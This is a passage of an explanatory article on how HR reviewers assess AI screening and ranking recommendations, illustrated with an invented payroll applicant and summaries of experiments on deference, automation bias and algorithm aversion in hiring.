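# Keeping HR reviewers expert enough to challenge AI recommendations

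## How HR professionals review AI recommendations

Human resources (HR) departments use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft job descriptions, search for candidates, score applications and summarise interviews. Some also use it on existing staff, for example in performance management. Employers generally say that a person makes the final decision. The reviewer is the HR professional who must accept, change or reject an AI recommendation about a person. Employers rely on reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes, and the EU's AI Act requires the people who do this work to be competent.

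Most of the research concerns hiring, so applying it to promotion, appraisal or dismissal is an extrapolation. The process looks similar because a person signs off on a score or summary in each case, but a manager reviewing a colleague of five years has evidence that a recruiter with a stranger's résumé lacks.

### One vacancy, from job design to offer

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, divide recruiting into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. They interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025 and catalogued the AI functions of the hiring software that came up in the interviews. A sample this small can show how people work with these tools, but not how common each habit is.

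An invented vacancy shows what a reviewer sees at each stage. A food manufacturer needs a payroll manager, and 140 people apply. One of them, Joan Pryce, ran payroll for nine years at a firm of similar size. She then left work for two and a half years to care for her father, and for the past year she has worked in a temporary payroll job. She meets every requirement of the post.

During job design, the recruiter talks to the head of finance about the role. An AI tool transcribes the conversation and drafts the job description, the interview questions and a rubric (the list of criteria for scoring applicants). One recruiter told Surati and colleagues about using Google's Gemini in much the same way. The reviewer sees a tidy document that looks finished. In the invented case, one line of the rubric gives points for continuous recent experience, although the head of finance only asked for someone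 up to date with payroll rules. The line stays in if nobody checks the rubric.

Sourcing is the search for people who might apply. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) describes how LinkedIn's recruiter product builds criteria from a search query, a job posting or an ideal candidate profile, then returns a ranked list of candidates. Other tools suggest search terms, which helps recruiters who don't know the vocabulary of a trade. The reviewer sees only the people who matched. Joan applied on her own, so this stage can't exclude her, but the recruiter might never see an equally good payroll manager with a career break who didn't apply.

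The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers mostly used automated tools early in recruitment, before any direct human contact, to score written applications, psychometric tests, behavioural games and interview transcripts. One company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places. Reading them at three minutes each would take 500 hours, which makes a cut-off score appealing. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that an application below the cut-off may be rejected without any recruiter looking at it. Some employers nevertheless classify such tools as decision support. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment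 are probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered to talk to the ICO, so they may not be typical.

The food manufacturer has no cut-off. Its software gives Joan 61 points out of 100 and puts her 31st of 140, with a note about limited recent experience. The recruiter plans to phone the top 15.

Screening tools can present their results in forms other than a ranked list. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six forms on four large language models. They built 210 résumés for 14 jobs by removing required qualifications from a baseline résumé or adding preferred ones, so they knew which version should do better. The table shows each form applied to Joan, with the weakness they found in it.

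| Form of output | What the reviewer might see for Joan | Weakness in the tests by Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist or reject | Reject | The least sensitive of the single-résumé judgements to a change in qualifications |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | 3 | Less sensitive than a 0–100 score |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 61 | The most sensitive, but the same number means different things on different models |
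| Rubric with a label per qualification | Recent experience: unclear | Models noticed a missing required qualification between 26% and 87% of the time |
| Comparison of two applicants | The other applicant is stronger | All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second |
| Ranking of several applicants | 31st of 140 | In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it stood last in the input |

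When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet the same model still shortlisted the résumé every time they asked for a yes or no. They also calculated the cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions. The cutoffs were 53 and 56 for two of the models and 73 for the other two, so Joan's 61 would pass on half of them. These were open-weight models reading AI-written résumés, and a commercial screening product may do better or worse.

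*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) also found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate's résumé. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) varied only the presentation of résumés, keeping the evidence of competence fixed, and found that screening decisions were still unstable. Joan might have had a different place on the list if her résumé had been laid out differently.

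Suppose the recruiter does interview Joan. An AI tool transcribes and summarizes the conversation, and the head of finance usually reads only the summary. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he puts these summaries in the file for the hiring manager, and that people very rarely go back to the transcript. Another uses the summaries to fill in candidates' scorecards. If one of the five sentences in Joan's summary is about her career break, a reader can't tell from it that they discussed the break for only thirty seconds of a forty-minute interview.

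None of the software in the catalogue covered the job offer. The head of finance, for example, chooses the new payroll manager, but by then AI has drafted the criteria, influenced who got an interview, and summarized the interviews.

The example does not assume that AI tools generally mark people down for career breaks. In *BiasLab* (2026), a test of bias in language models, all ten models leaned towards agreeing that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as those without one. However, a model's response to a general statement is weak evidence of how it will score a particular résumé. The paper's authors also know of no published study that directly established whether people with gaps do perform as well once hired. Employers cannot assume that the human reviewer is neutral either. According to *Couldn't Care Less?* (D'hert, El Haj and Baert, 2025), former carers often face discrimination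 when they return to the labour market. The paper describes an experiment with professional recruiters to find out which breaks trigger this discrimination and why.

### What the reviewer needs to challenge the ranking

Reviewers need domain expertise, the knowledge of jobs, candidates, assessment methods and employment law that lets them judge a case without the AI. For example, a recruiter might wonder whether Joan, whom the AI ranked 31st for a payroll manager job, should be higher. To have a good reason to move her up, he has to know what a payroll manager does in a month, and that her year back in payroll work has included a tax year-end. He also needs a way to assess the evidence, such as checking her record against the requirements he applies to the top 15 candidates, or giving her and them the same sample payroll problem.

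Much of what recruiters know is hard to write down. *Considerations on Human-AI Collaboration in Knowledge Work* (Ala-Luopa, Koivunen and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 recruitment experts in Finland, who spoke of tacit knowledge about job titles, salaries, regional differences and which organisations are similar. According to research the paper cites, this kind of expertise comes from repeated practice with a clear goal and immediate feedback. Recruiters get plenty of practice but less feedback, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

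AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and how they fail. The recruiter needs to know that a score of 61 isn't a measurement like a weight, though he doesn't need to be able to build a model. He also needs to ask whether the software ranked applicants by scoring each one separately or by comparing them with each other. If it compared them, the order in which it processed the résumés may have affected Joan's place. He should also ask which line of the rubric she lost points on.

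A reviewer can understand the job being filled without understanding the AI tool, or the reverse. A recruiter with twenty years of experience in payroll hiring may accept a candidate's AI score without question, while an HR analyst who could explain exactly why the score is unreliable may be unable to tell whether the candidate can run a payroll.

Seniority doesn't guarantee that a reviewer has recent screening experience or understands the AI tool. An HR director may not have screened an application for years. Senior people tend to use AI more. In a survey by SHRM, an American professional body for HR, 73% of those at director level and above had started using AI for work by 2025, compared with 65% of staff without managerial duties. But using an AI tool to draft a memo teaches little about how it ranks applicants.

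The recruiter also needs the right working conditions. He needs time, because reviewing the 125 applicants below the top 15 would take more than six hours at three minutes each. He needs enough confidence in his own reading to trust it over a number. He also needs authority, because noticing the problem won't help Joan if he can't change the order in the software or his manager treats every change as a delay. When he has all of these, he can make a meaningful challenge, which means questioning a recommendation for job-related reasons, with the power to change the outcome. Moving Joan up because she seemed pleasant on the phone would not be a meaningful challenge.

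### Deference, aversion and the four outcomes of a review

Deference means accepting an AI recommendation without forming a judgement. If an AI ranks Joan 31st among the applicants and the recruiter phones the top 15 without opening her file, he has deferred, whether or not the ranking was right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and overlook evidence against it. A recruiter with this bias might read about Joan's nine years in payroll and still leave her in 31st place.

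Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Ala-Luopa and colleagues note in their review that research has found both reliance on algorithms and aversion to them. Aversion is more likely when people have wrong expectations of the system, feel they lack control over the decision, or receive advice that goes against their intuition.

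The record of a decision seldom shows which of these was at work, because an accepted ranking looks the same whether the reviewer thought about it for an hour or not at all. One remedy is to collect an unaided judgement, which the reviewer makes before seeing the AI's output or without seeing it at all. Had the recruiter given Joan 80 points from her résumé alone, he would have seen the 19-point gap from the AI's score and known to examine it. Making such judgements takes practice, and a recruiter who only ever works from ranked lists gets little. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it.

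Any review of a recommendation ends in one of four ways.

| | Reviewer accepts it | Reviewer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | A correct decision stands | The reviewer introduces an error (a false override) |
| The AI was wrong | The error goes through | The reviewer corrects the error, if the change is the right one |

Judging a reviewer's record takes two rates. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations right. A reviewer who corrects 8 of the 20 wrong ones has a catch rate of 40%. If the same reviewer also wrongly changes 12 of the 80 correct ones, a false override rate of 15%, then 76 decisions end up right, four fewer than if the employer had accepted every recommendation.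 With an AI that is right 80% of the time, review increases the number of correct decisions only if the catch rate is more than four times the false override rate.

In live hiring, nobody can fill in the table with certainty, because the employer never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. A test can avoid this problem by using a seeded error, which is a known mistake placed in a test case to see whether the reviewer notices it.

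### Adoption and training in 2026

In December 2025, SHRM surveyed HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (1,908 according to the main text, 1,722 according to the method note). The survey found that 39% of HR functions used AI and another 7% planned to introduce it during 2026. The share using AI was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. Recruiting was the most common area, at 27% of organisations. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026), which draws on the same research, reports that seven of the ten most common uses were in recruiting, including résumé screening and candidate matching.

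Figures for individual use are higher. HRCI (2026), which certifies HR professionals, reports that more than three quarters of them use AI regularly, though another of its reports puts the share at 71%. Much of this use is drafting messages and summarising policies, often with tools built into everyday software, so these figures don't show how many HR professionals review AI recommendations about people.

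Training has not kept up with the use of AI in HR. HRCI found that nearly 60% of HR professionals report little or no AI training. In its worldwide survey of 4,583 people in late 2025, *The State of HR* (2026), more than half said their employer offers none. HRCI has an interest in professional training, but a separate Irish study by the CIPD, the professional body for HR, had similar results, with a sample of 330 according to HR Headquarters. Only a third of organisations had provided employees with AI training, according to the Irish Examiner's *Senior managers not ready for AI transition, says study*, and 67% of HR professionals named AI skills as their top development priority.

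HR professionals are more confident than you might expect from these numbers. In another poll, which YouGov ran for the CIPD in January and February 2026, 64% said they were confident that they understood the limitations of AI tools. The poll did not test whether they could spot a bad recommendation.

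## How often reviewers follow wrong recommendations

Two large experiments on how people respond to biased hiring advice from AI got very different results. In an American experiment, people copied the AI's bias almost exactly, following it up to 90% of the time when it was extreme. In the other, HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

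Both experiments measured whether people's choices moved towards the applicants the AI favoured. Neither included a deliberate, obvious mistake about one applicant to see who would correct it, so neither number measures how often reviewers catch errors.

### Copying a biased shortlist

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment led from the University of Washington. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel that pays research participants, and got usable data from 528. The participants were members of the public, not HR specialists. The experiment covered eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight badly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

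Each participant screened applicants for four vacancies. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on which comparison the participant was in. The fifth applicant was unqualified. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union.

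The four qualified applicants were about equally good. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, 40 other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings for each occupation. Anyone who chose three of those four had to favour one racial group by two to one. The researchers could count how often White applicants got the majority, which should be about half the time without bias.

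Participants screened the first vacancy without AI. For the other three, a green tick or a red cross appeared beside each applicant. The researchers told participants that these marks came from new AI tools, but had chosen the marks themselves. With neutral advice, one applicant from each group got a tick. With severely biased advice, both applicants from one group got ticks and neither from the other did. For moderately biased advice, the researchers ran the résumés through three real language models, which mostly preferred White applicants, and then ticked White applicants at the same rate. Other participants saw the same degree of bias in favour of the non-White applicants.

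The table shows how often the AI's advice favoured White applicants and how often participants did. The participants' figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
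| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias for non-White applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for non-White applicants | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants' choices did not differ significantly between no advice and neutral advice. Under moderate bias, their choice rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. They showed some resistance only to severe bias, about one time in ten for the well-paid jobs and one time in seven for the others. The findings on severe bias are firmer, because three of the eight comparisons of moderate bias with no advice or neutral advice were not statistically significant.

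When its advice was severely biased, the AI ticked two people from its preferred group, and participants had to choose three. Anyone who accepted both therefore favoured that group, whoever they chose third. The 90% figure means that participants accepted both about nine times in ten.

The experiment is good evidence that a human reviewer won't filter out an AI's bias between similar applicants, but it doesn't show that people would choose a weak applicant over a strong one because the AI told them to. Participants had four minutes to choose among four equally good applicants, so the AI's tick was an easy way to break a tie, and nobody who followed it picked a worse candidate. The harm appears only when many such choices favour the same kind of applicant.

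Wilson and colleagues also excluded about a third of the 2,300 completed screenings. They removed 345 (15%) because the participant had chosen the unqualified applicant, and another 429 after finding an error in how often the early neutral and moderate recommendations favoured each group, which left 1,526. Removing inattentive participants is normal practice, but the AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so participants who chose that applicant in screenings with advice had also wrongly departed from the AI. Excluding those screenings may make agreement with the AI look a little higher than it was.

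### Experience, opinions of the AI and the bias test

Wilson and colleagues asked participants whether they had a great deal of experience of hiring or managing employees, a small amount, or none. The answers did not help to explain participants' choices, and neither did how much they had heard about employers using AI. However, this analysis was exploratory. The researchers started with a long list of possible factors and removed those that added little to the model, a method they recommend only for finding ideas to test later. The question also combined hiring with managing, so someone who had supervised a shop for ten years and never read a résumé could truthfully claim a great deal of experience. The result is therefore weak evidence about recruiters and almost no evidence about domain expertise.

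Participants' opinions of the AI affected their choices, but less than one might hope. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Among participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them, the effect depended on the direction of the bias. Severe bias that matched the familiar stereotype, with White applicants recommended for well-paid jobs and non-White applicants for badly paid ones, shifted their choices by only 4% on average, while severe bias against the stereotype shifted them by 49.3%. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people can discount a bias they have been taught to expect but miss one they haven't.

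The experiment included a possible remedy, an implicit association test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias. The test measures how fast people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Among participants who took the test before screening applicants, preference for Black and Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs was about 13% higher than among those who took it afterwards, and preference for Asian applicants for low-paid jobs was about 13% lower.

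That result is tentative. The combined effect of test order and job type was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons between people who took the test first and people who took it last was. The effect of taking the test first also did not differ significantly between kinds of advice, so it may have made people choose a little less stereotypically in general without making them any better at resisting the AI. People's test scores did not predict their choices, so if the test helped at all, it probably worked as a reminder.

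### Professionals who mostly went their own way

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran its experiment on people more like the reviewers employers rely on. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from HR and half from banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Nearly half had more than five years' experience in their field.

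The researchers wanted real applicants whose performance they could check. In February 2023 they had 528 members of the public (coincidentally the same number as in the American study) spend five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. On average, these people got 61 sums right. They became the applicants for a job adding up numbers. In the banking half of the study, the same people decided how much of a loan to pay back.

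The researchers then trained two versions of an AI on the results. The discriminatory version used gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version left out gender and nationality.

That summer, each HR professional made 12 hiring choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the discriminatory one. Everyone saw six facts about each applicant, and those with AI also saw a grade for each fact and an overall grade. The professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums. The researchers told those with AI which version they had, and warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

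The warning made no difference, and the professionals followed both versions equally often, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair one more. They didn't follow either version very much. The two applicants in a pair were never more than two grades apart, and even when the gap was two grades, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time.

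HR professionals lost money by ignoring the AI. Those with the discriminatory AI hired people who averaged 59.9 correct sums, and accepting every recommendation would have raised that average to 64.8. With the fair AI, the figures were 59.9 and 61.2. People hired by professionals with no AI averaged 59.1, which was no better than picking at random. The comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on whom to test it, but the professionals clearly weren't overruling it because they had better judgment.

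It is also hard to say which recommendations were wrong. The discriminatory AI better predicted who would add up the most numbers, so a professional who wanted the highest pay should have followed it. But a real employer who selected people by gender and nationality would be breaking EU law. A reviewer who rejects such a recommendation might be doing the job properly even if the person hired is predicted to perform worse. Anyone who measures how often reviewers catch errors has to decide beforehand whether an accurate but unlawful recommendation counts as one.

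### Did they ignore the advice?

Early accounts of the study made the professionals sound more independent than they were. *Fair decision-making*, a March 2024 news article from the EU Policy Lab, which ran the project, stated that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference talk abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, stated that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases, but in the final report that is the rate for the strongest recommendations only.

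The final report also shows that a better grade raised an applicant's chances, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. It would be fairer to describe the advice as a weak influence than as largely ignored.

The professionals resisted most of the AI's advice, but even a weak influence can change who gets hired. Without AI, the professionals as a group favoured women. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory one. According to the final report, the reversal was strongest among male professionals. Italian applicants also fared worse under the discriminatory AI.

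The conference paper concludes that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That is right on one common definition, since the professionals turned down advice that was better than their own judgement. However, nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a human, so it does not show whether the professionals disliked taking advice from an algorithm or gave little weight to anyone's opinion but their own.

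Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants afterwards how far they had relied on the AI. The participants' answers had no significant relationship with how often they had followed it. Professionals who had used the discriminatory AI rated it as fair as the others rated the fair one, even though the instructions had told them what it did. Employers should therefore not put much weight on reviewers' own accounts of whether they think for themselves.

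Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 participants who volunteered. Most were positive about AI at work, especially for processing data. They trusted it less to guide a decision and least of all to judge soft qualities, and several doubted that it could rate an interview. They wanted to know whether its recommendations had turned out to be right, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override it.

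The interviews also showed, as the choices alone could not, that participants saw themselves as representing their employer and that some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. One banker remarked, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." That person has noticed the bias and decided that objecting isn't their job, and practice at spotting errors would not change that. With only 13 volunteers, the study cannot show how common this attitude is.

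### Following advice that fits a prejudice

A reviewer may follow algorithmic advice selectively, accepting it when it matches their existing stereotypes or beliefs. Researchers call this selective adherence, a term that comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study of public-sector decisions. They found no general automation bias, but participants relied more on a negative score when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

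In hiring, a reviewer who distrusts applicants from a certain group would let an AI's unfairly low scores for them stand, but correct unfairly low scores for everyone else. The reviewer's regular overrides would make them look independent, while the bias against that group would remain.

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) looked for this in a hiring experiment with 260 German speakers, 78.5% of whom had no HR experience. Participants reviewed eight applicants for a job managing AI projects and eight for a software developer job. Each applicant had a short profile, a photo and a score from 0 to 100%, which participants could change with a slider. For half the participants, the scores were fair. For the other half, applicants with a Turkish background scored 10% lower than equally qualified Germans.

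People who saw biased scores made slightly larger changes to them than people who saw fair scores, and were dissatisfied with the final selection 60% of the time instead of 50%. But when the researchers asked whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants, only 54 of the 130 people who had seen biased scores (about 41%) said it had. So did 15 of the 130 who had seen fair scores (12%), which suggests that some of the correct answers were guesses. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. Some evidently corrected scores that looked wrong without seeing what the errors had in common.

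The evidence that prejudice decided who followed the advice is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach measured attitudes towards Turkish people in three ways and compared each with the size of participants' score changes in each of the two rounds. Only one of the six comparisons was significant, with people who had warmer feelings towards Turkish people changing the scores more in the manager round. The correlation was only 0.16 and would not be significant after a standard correction for running six tests. Its p-value is also consistent with a sample of all 260 participants, half of whom saw no bias. The measure counted changes in either direction, so larger changes did not necessarily help the Turkish applicants. People with more negative feelings were also less likely to report a bias. The evidence for this is somewhat stronger, but the relationship explained only 5% of the variation.

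The Joint Research Centre study had more participants, and they were professionals. Before seeing any applicants, they stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. The more strongly people preferred a gender or nationality, the more often they chose applicants who had it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in their conference paper that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the discriminatory AI more often when its recommendations matched those preferences.

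A simpler explanation is that the professionals were following their own preferences, which influenced choices about as much without AI as with either version of it. Someone who prefers German applicants will choose them anyway, and when the AI also recommends them, the choice will look like following advice. To tell the two apart, researchers would need each professional's unaided judgement of the same applicants.

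People's preferences did not count for more when they had the AI's help. This is also mildly reassuring because some economists have worried that a fair AI could help a prejudiced reviewer to discriminate more precisely, by ranking people on merit and leaving the reviewer to adjust the close calls.

### Why some people copy and others overrule

The two large experiments found effects of very different sizes. In one, severe bias towards White applicants raised the share of participants who favoured them for well-paid jobs by 41 percentage points. In the Joint Research Centre study, the strongest grades took choices only about five points above chance. The first experiment used a tick or a cross, which is an all-or-nothing verdict, whereas the European professionals never saw a gap of more than two grades, and a milder recommendation should move people less. That probably explains some of the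 difference, but not all of it.

Confidence is a more likely explanation than expertise for why the professionals resisted the AI and the non-professionals copied it. HR professionals have no special skill at guessing who can add up quickly, and their unaided choices were no better than chance. The professionals rated their confidence in their choices at about 3.3 out of 4, and people who select staff or borrowers for a living may be used to trusting their own opinion whether or not it is a good one. A field experiment with 181 recruiters is a better test of what expertise adds.

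The tasks differed at least as much as the people. The Americans had under a minute per résumé and almost nothing to distinguish the four qualified applicants, so the ticks gave them a basis for choosing. The Europeans compared two people on six facts. They had just stated which characteristics they preferred and seen those preferences in a table, so they had their own rule to weigh against the AI's recommendation. The grades for each fact, a simple form of explanation, may also have made it easier to disagree with the overall grade.

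Payment probably doesn't explain the gap. The Americans got a flat fee, while the Europeans earned more for better choices, which should have encouraged the Europeans to follow the AI's advice. But they had little way of learning that the advice was worth taking.

The most likely explanation is that people copy an AI when they have no view of their own and overrule it when they do, even if their view is poor. No experiment here varied one of these conditions while holding the others constant, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the same recruiter could do both in one afternoon. Halfway down a list of 140 applicants, the résumés look much alike, and he would tend to leave the AI's order unchanged. But he may have a firm opinion about career breaks and move an applicant who has had one up or down because of it. Similarly, a manager appraising a familiar colleague might overrule an AI more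 often than a recruiter does, though this extrapolates from hiring.

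## Why reviewers who lack skill or confidence defer

A recruiter might leave Joan Pryce in 31st place for any of four reasons. He may not know enough about payroll work to judge her application. He may know payroll well but misunderstand her score. He may think she deserves a higher place but assume the software's ranking is more reliable than his own judgment. Or he may be sure the ranking is wrong but lack the time or authority to change it.

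Joan gets no phone call in any of these cases, but the employer would need a different remedy for each. A course on language models won't help a recruiter whose manager forbids changes to the ranking. The table shows how each reason might appear in practice.

| Reason | What the recruiter does with Joan's file | What the employer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| He can't judge the case | Reads her résumé and can't tell whether a year of temporary payroll work keeps someone up to date | His unaided ratings are poor, or he can't give job-related reasons for them |
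| He can't interpret the output | Takes 61 points to mean a 61% chance of doing the job well | His unaided ratings are good, but he gets factual questions about the ranking wrong |
| He feels unqualified to object | Would have given her 80, sees 61 and lowers his own score | His unaided ratings are good, but they move towards the AI's once he sees it |
| He lacks standing or time | Tells a colleague that the ranking is wrong and phones the top 15 anyway | He can point out errors in private but rarely corrects them in the software |

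These signs are suggestions and haven't been validated as a test. One recruiter may have several of the problems. A recruiter who sees a mistake but lets it stand hasn't strictly deferred, because he has formed his own judgement.

### Trust in the AI and confidence in oneself

When a reviewer and an AI disagree, the reviewer's choice depends on how much he trusts his own judgement compared with the AI's. He can therefore overrule an AI he trusts a great deal, or follow one he thinks poorly of because he thinks even less of his own judgement.

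*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reviews older research, which found that people who felt able to do a task unaided trusted automation less. Knowledge of the field had a similar effect. Experienced drivers of farm vehicles were more reluctant than novices to rely on automatic collision alarms, and people who knew an industry relied less on an AI assistant when its output was wrong. Many of these tasks were simpler than choosing an employee.

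Confidence helps only if it matches ability. Suppose an AI gets 80% of yes-or-no recommendations right, a recruiter gets 90% right on his own, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the recruiter is right about 69% of the time, so he should usually keep his own answer. But if he believes he is right only 60% of the time, the AI will seem more reliable, and he will defer to it, giving up more correct judgements than wrong ones. A recruiter who really is right 60% of the time but believes it is 90% will make the opposite mistake and reject good advice.

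Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and their accuracy. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a general experiment on AI-assisted decisions, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. This improved some people's calibration and worsened others', depending on their initial confidence and accuracy. People whose calibration had worsened accepted the AI's correct predictions less often and made more errors. They also accepted fewer of its wrong predictions, because they had become more confident and relied more on their own decisions.

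Encouraging reviewers to be more confident could therefore raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. How certain the software appears also matters. A screening tool that presents every score as highly certain might make an unsure recruiter feel surer of himself, although he has learned nothing about the job.

### Recruiters who followed the adviser they trusted less

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux also ran an experiment with 694 people in France who screened applicants as part of their work. About half had at least three years' screening experience. Each participant read an advertisement for an HR manager and two short résumés. One applicant matched the job exactly. The other was clearly less suitable and differed from the first in experience, education, languages and management skills.

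A control group received no advice. The others read a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or a fictional AI product called HR Predict. Some recommendations favoured the weaker applicant. Participants then scored the two applicants, chose one, and rated how much they trusted the advice.

Participants trusted the agency head more than HR Predict, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale, and the gap was almost the same when both advisers were wrong. But they followed HR Predict's wrong recommendation more often. Without advice, 35.8% chose the weaker applicant, compared with 40% when the agency head recommended that applicant and 55.4% when HR Predict did.

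The recruiters may have assumed that the algorithm had detected something in the résumés that they had missed, as Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest, which would mean they felt unqualified to object. However, the experiment didn't ask people why they chose as they did. More than a third of the control group also preferred the weaker applicant, so many of those who agreed with HR Predict would have made the same choice without it. The difference from the control group, about 20 percentage points, is a better estimate of its effect.

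Recruiters who felt more competent at hiring trusted both advisers slightly more, and expertise made no significant difference to trust. The researchers had expected confident and experienced recruiters to trust the algorithm less. The study measured expertise by combining years of experience with the number of applications a recruiter usually screened. A recruiter who had screened many applications badly would count as an expert, so the expertise result is weak evidence about the effect of skill.

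Another analysis found that recruiters with more of this experience were more likely to choose the weaker applicant when HR Predict recommended that person, while those who trusted their own evaluation were less likely to. Both results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to the text, the analysis covers the 156 people who received wrong advice from HR Predict, but the table lists 287 observations, the number who received any advice from it. Given these problems, the analysis is not good evidence that experience makes recruiters more likely to accept wrong advice.

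The gap between trust and behaviour is better supported, and it is consistent with the Joint Research Centre experiment, in which professionals' actions did not match what they said. A recruiter may sincerely say she distrusts algorithms and still choose the applicant an algorithm recommends.

### Following wrong advice without noticing

A reviewer who privately disagrees with a recommendation needs encouragement or authority to challenge it, but neither will help a reviewer who hasn't noticed the error. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) report five experiments with 1,403 people that help to distinguish these two cases.

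Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They compared 16 two-page résumés with a list of criteria and marked each applicant as suitable or unsuitable. Half the applicants met the criteria. Most participants also saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was right three quarters of the time.

One of the experiments used 242 HR employees, with an average age of 27 and about three years' experience. They had 45 seconds per résumé. Some believed the advice came from software, and others believed it came from a new colleague. The believed source made no significant difference to their accuracy.

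The HR employees were right 68.2% of the time without advice, 71.4% of the time with correct advice, and 55.9% of the time with wrong advice. Since every decision was a yes or a no, those who received advice overrode about 56% of the wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and about 29% of the correct ones (the false override rate). When advice is right 75% of the time, review improves on accepting all of it only if the catch rate is more than three times the false override rate, and here it was less than twice as high. The employees who received advice were right between 67% and 68% of the time overall, and they would have reached 75% by accepting all of it.

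When the advice was wrong, the HR employees made the wrong decision in 44% of cases, compared with 32% for people without advice. The wrong advice therefore added about 12 percentage points to the error rate.

Most people who followed wrong advice apparently didn't realise it was wrong. In a version of the experiment with 370 students, they rated its quality about as highly as when they followed correct advice. Cecil and colleagues found similar patterns in the other experiments. On average, people were slightly less confident when the advice was wrong. Among HR employees who thought the advice came from AI, the difference was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. They may have felt slightly uneasy, but often not enough to change their answer.

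The reviewers in this experiment hardly needed domain expertise, so their mistakes don't show that they lacked it. The researchers gave them strict criteria, and a careful reader could have got every answer right without knowing anything about quality management. Haste and inattention could explain many of the mistakes. Real recruiters have more discretion, which gives an expert more scope to disagree with the software for good reasons but makes it harder to tell who was right.

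In the remaining three experiments, Cecil and colleagues tried to help people notice errors by explaining the AI's advice. They tested this only on students, having found that students and HR employees made similar decisions. The first kind of explanation was a heatmap that coloured words in the résumé more darkly the more important they supposedly were to the AI. The heatmap didn't significantly improve decisions, whether the advice was right or wrong.

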